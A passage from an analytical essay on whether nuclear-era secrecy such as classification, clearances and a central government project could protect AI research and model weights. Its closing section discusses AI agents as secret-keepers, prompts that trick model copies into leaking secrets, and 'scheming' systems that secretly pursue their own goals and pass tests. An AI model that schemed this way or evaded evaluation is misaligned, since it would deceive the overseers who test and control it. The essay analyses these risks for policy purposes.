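The president couldn't easily do this alone. The current executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, controls or paid for. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that a new law would be necessary.

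They also expect a serious First Amendment problem. Courts have long protected academic research as speech, and would probably protect commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. Stopping researchers from publishing would be a prior restraint, which is unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A judge accepted that the government had shown this once, in the *Progressive* case, but no higher court reviewed the reasoning.

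Computer code makes the question harder. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required him to get a government license before publishing an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal court in California agreed that the program was speech and the license requirement was a prior restraint. An appeals court considered the case but didn't extend this protection to object code, the form of a program that only machines read. The litigation ended without a binding rule.

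Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects an AI algorithm but not a model's weights. Researchers can use an algorithm to explain an idea to each other, while a file of a trillion numbers mainly makes a machine work. If they are right, the government could restrict the release of weights much more easily than it could block a paper on how to train them. But weights are already easier to guard than methods, which a researcher can carry away in memory.

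A narrow law would also be more likely to pass the test for prior restraint. A court might let the government block publication of a working attack on bank encryption, because a criminal could use the attack the same day. It almost certainly wouldn't let the government block a paper on a somewhat faster way to train models, since a reader would still need a data center and months of work to do any harm.

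It would also be hard to define what a broad law covers. In 1946 Congress could make "all data" on atomic weapons secret because the government's own program produced nearly all of it. Today thousands of companies and universities do AI research, and the same training method can improve a weapons model or a translation app. A "born secret" rule for AI would cover people who had no idea they were producing secrets. It also couldn't make other countries give up research that has already been published.

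Mark and Scher suggest that nuclear secrecy may have worked indirectly, citing the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and the lack of well-known reports of terrorists having one. This is weak evidence for classifying research. Terrorists would have needed plutonium or enriched uranium even with a perfect design, so control of materials explains their failure to get a weapon better than control of information does. Advanced chips are the closest AI equivalent to plutonium, and a government can track them without censoring published research.

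As an alternative, Mark and Scher consider requiring a license to release a dangerous model. They think courts would be more likely to accept this, because a licensing process can include clear standards and appeals. Its main weakness is that an agency could take longer to write a rule than a company takes to develop several generations of models.

The burden of classification would depend on how many people it covered. A Top Secret clearance recently took an average of 243 days. Wheatley reports that some experts estimate the best Chinese models are about 90 days behind the leading American ones. If researchers had to stop work while they waited for clearances, the delay could be more than twice as long as the American lead. Any workable law would have to let existing staff keep working under temporary clearances, as Oppenheimer did.

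### A central government project

Bringing the leading researchers into one government project would be the greatest use of state power. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as humans. The TechRadar opinion piece *AI security Is key to U.S. dominance in the AI arms race* proposes a Department of AI Acceleration that would "assemble the greatest minds in a single place".

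Congress could fund such a project, but the president probably couldn't take over the companies without Congress's approval. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize steel mills during the Korean War. If Congress authorized a takeover, the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners.

Buying the AI industry would be extremely expensive for the government. The United States spent $4.9 billion on atomic energy up to mid-1951. Even adjusted for inflation, that is a small fraction of the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners said in 2025 they intended to spend on data centers over four years. The government would also be buying an industry that already has shareholders, customers and foreign offices, whereas in 1942 it was building a new one.

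A central project could use tighter controls than a private company can. Everyone could work at a few guarded sites, and the domestic competition that pushes companies to neglect security would largely disappear. But researchers who declined to join would already know the methods. So would foreign researchers whom the project refused to clear, and some of them would probably go to work for its rivals.

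Secrecy could also make foreign governments more determined to spy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that a Manhattan Project for AI would alarm China and invite sabotage. The first Manhattan Project could hide its purpose from Germany, but a project that needs enormous data centers and a public vote on its funding could not. Even the Soviet Union couldn't hide its plutonium plants from spy planes and satellites.

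### How much time secrecy could buy

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord argues from atomic espionage that secrecy gains little lead time. The dates partly support this. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima, and in 1951 Congress's atomic energy committee guessed that spies had saved the Soviets at least 18 months. Without spies, the American monopoly might have lasted about five and a half years instead of four.

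Whether 18 months is "little" depends on what a country does with the time. But the argument is convincing against the view that secrecy can stop a rival permanently. It may be even stronger for AI methods, because a rival that learns one can use it without first having to mine a material like uranium.

Rivals may also find the method themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently discovered the weaknesses in encryption. If two companies in San Francisco can do that within months of each other, a Chinese company with similar models probably can too. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Wheatley also reports a concern that the American pause could help Chinese companies catch up.

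Keeping a method secret therefore delays a rival by roughly the time the rival would need to rediscover it. That could be years for a strange idea that nobody else is looking for, but only weeks for the obvious next step. Officials would have to guess which kind of idea they had, as physicists did in 1940. The physicists guessed well about graphite, partly because German scientists happened to make a mistake.

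Ord's argument is much less persuasive for model weights, because nobody can rediscover a particular set of weights by thinking. A rival that can't steal them has to spend the money and computing time to train its own model. Guarding weights can therefore preserve a lead for as long as that training takes, even if every method is public, so security levels look more worthwhile than a law against publishing.

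### Rules that the public can't see

Secrecy can also hide dangers from people who could fix them. The AEC's successors and the Soviet plutonium industry both had to admit to contamination long after people had been exposed to it, and an AI company or agency could similarly conceal a failed safety test.

Some government oversight of AI is already secret. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and sometimes slows them down, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but approves of the government's approach to the encryption problem. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described a federal safety process in August with many confidential details.

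A coalition from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish its rules for reviewing models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that big companies had seen the rules in advance, while developers who give their models away had largely been left out. A small developer can't design a model to pass a review whose rules it hasn't read. Without the rules, outsiders also can't tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous or because a competitor had better connections.

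Some safety test questions and results may explain how to build a weapon, but that doesn't justify hiding who carries out the review, what standard they apply or how many models they stop. The AEC published regular reports while keeping its weapons stocks secret, and the White House could do something similar.

The NSA is also hard to trust with this job, because it both fixes weaknesses and exploits them. Soghoian said that outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". A company that tells the NSA about a flaw first can't be sure the agency will help fix it.

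### If AI does the research

All these proposals assume that many people need to know the secrets. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, which could reduce the number of people who do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicts that companies will use their most advanced models internally first, partly to do the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive. Some models might never be released.

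Los Alamos had roughly one spy for every 1,000 people each year. At that rate, by the formula for leaks, 2,000 researchers who all know a secret have about a 0.25 percent chance of going three years without a leak. If AI agents do most of the work and only 100 people know the secret, the chance rises to about 74 percent. The real improvement would be smaller, because foreign agencies would concentrate on those 100 people.

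AI agents that do research would also know its secrets. In some ways they make good secret-keepers. An agent can't move to a competitor or go to a conference, and it has no family to threaten. The company can compartmentalize the work, as General Groves did, by giving each copy only the files for its task. It can also record everything the copy does and erase its working memory afterward. But research would still suffer if nobody could combine results, as happened with the Navy's work on thermal diffusion. At least one agent or person would need to see most of the project, and would be the best target for an attacker.

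A message that tricks one copy of a model into revealing a secret will probably work on the other copies too, whereas a spy who wanted information from 1,000 scientists had to persuade each of them separately. The formula assumes that leaks are independent, so it would badly underestimate the chance of everything leaking at once.

The need-to-know rule would also have to change, because an internal model can produce controlled information on demand, even if no file contains it. In one alleged case, Abdulrahman Alfozan used an internal AI tool at OpenAI to learn about executives' meetings. Companies in other industries log who opens stored files. Khawam and Schnabel recommend that AI companies instead log what employees ask a model and what it answers.

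A government can't clear an AI agent the way it clears a person, because an agent has no past associations to investigate and a prison sentence wouldn't deter it. A company can instead test the agent with thousands of invented attempts to obtain secrets, far more than any investigator could try on an applicant. But Stix and colleagues worry about "scheming" systems, which secretly pursue their own goals and could behave well in the tests. Such a system could have the same broad access that George Koval had at Oak Ridge, and would work much faster.

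Restricting information to fewer people also leaves fewer who could report a problem. Stix and colleagues warn that a company could gain enormous power from its internal models without the public or the government noticing. OpenAI later dismissed Mikita Balesni, who co-wrote the paper, in its dispute over sensitive information.

They recommend different levels of access to internal models, possibly with security clearances for the highest. A separate board would oversee how the company uses these models, and the company would tell selected staff and government agencies what the models can do. Deliberately informing more people would slightly increase the risk of a leak, but a company where AI does most of the research will need some people who understand the work and are free to object to it.
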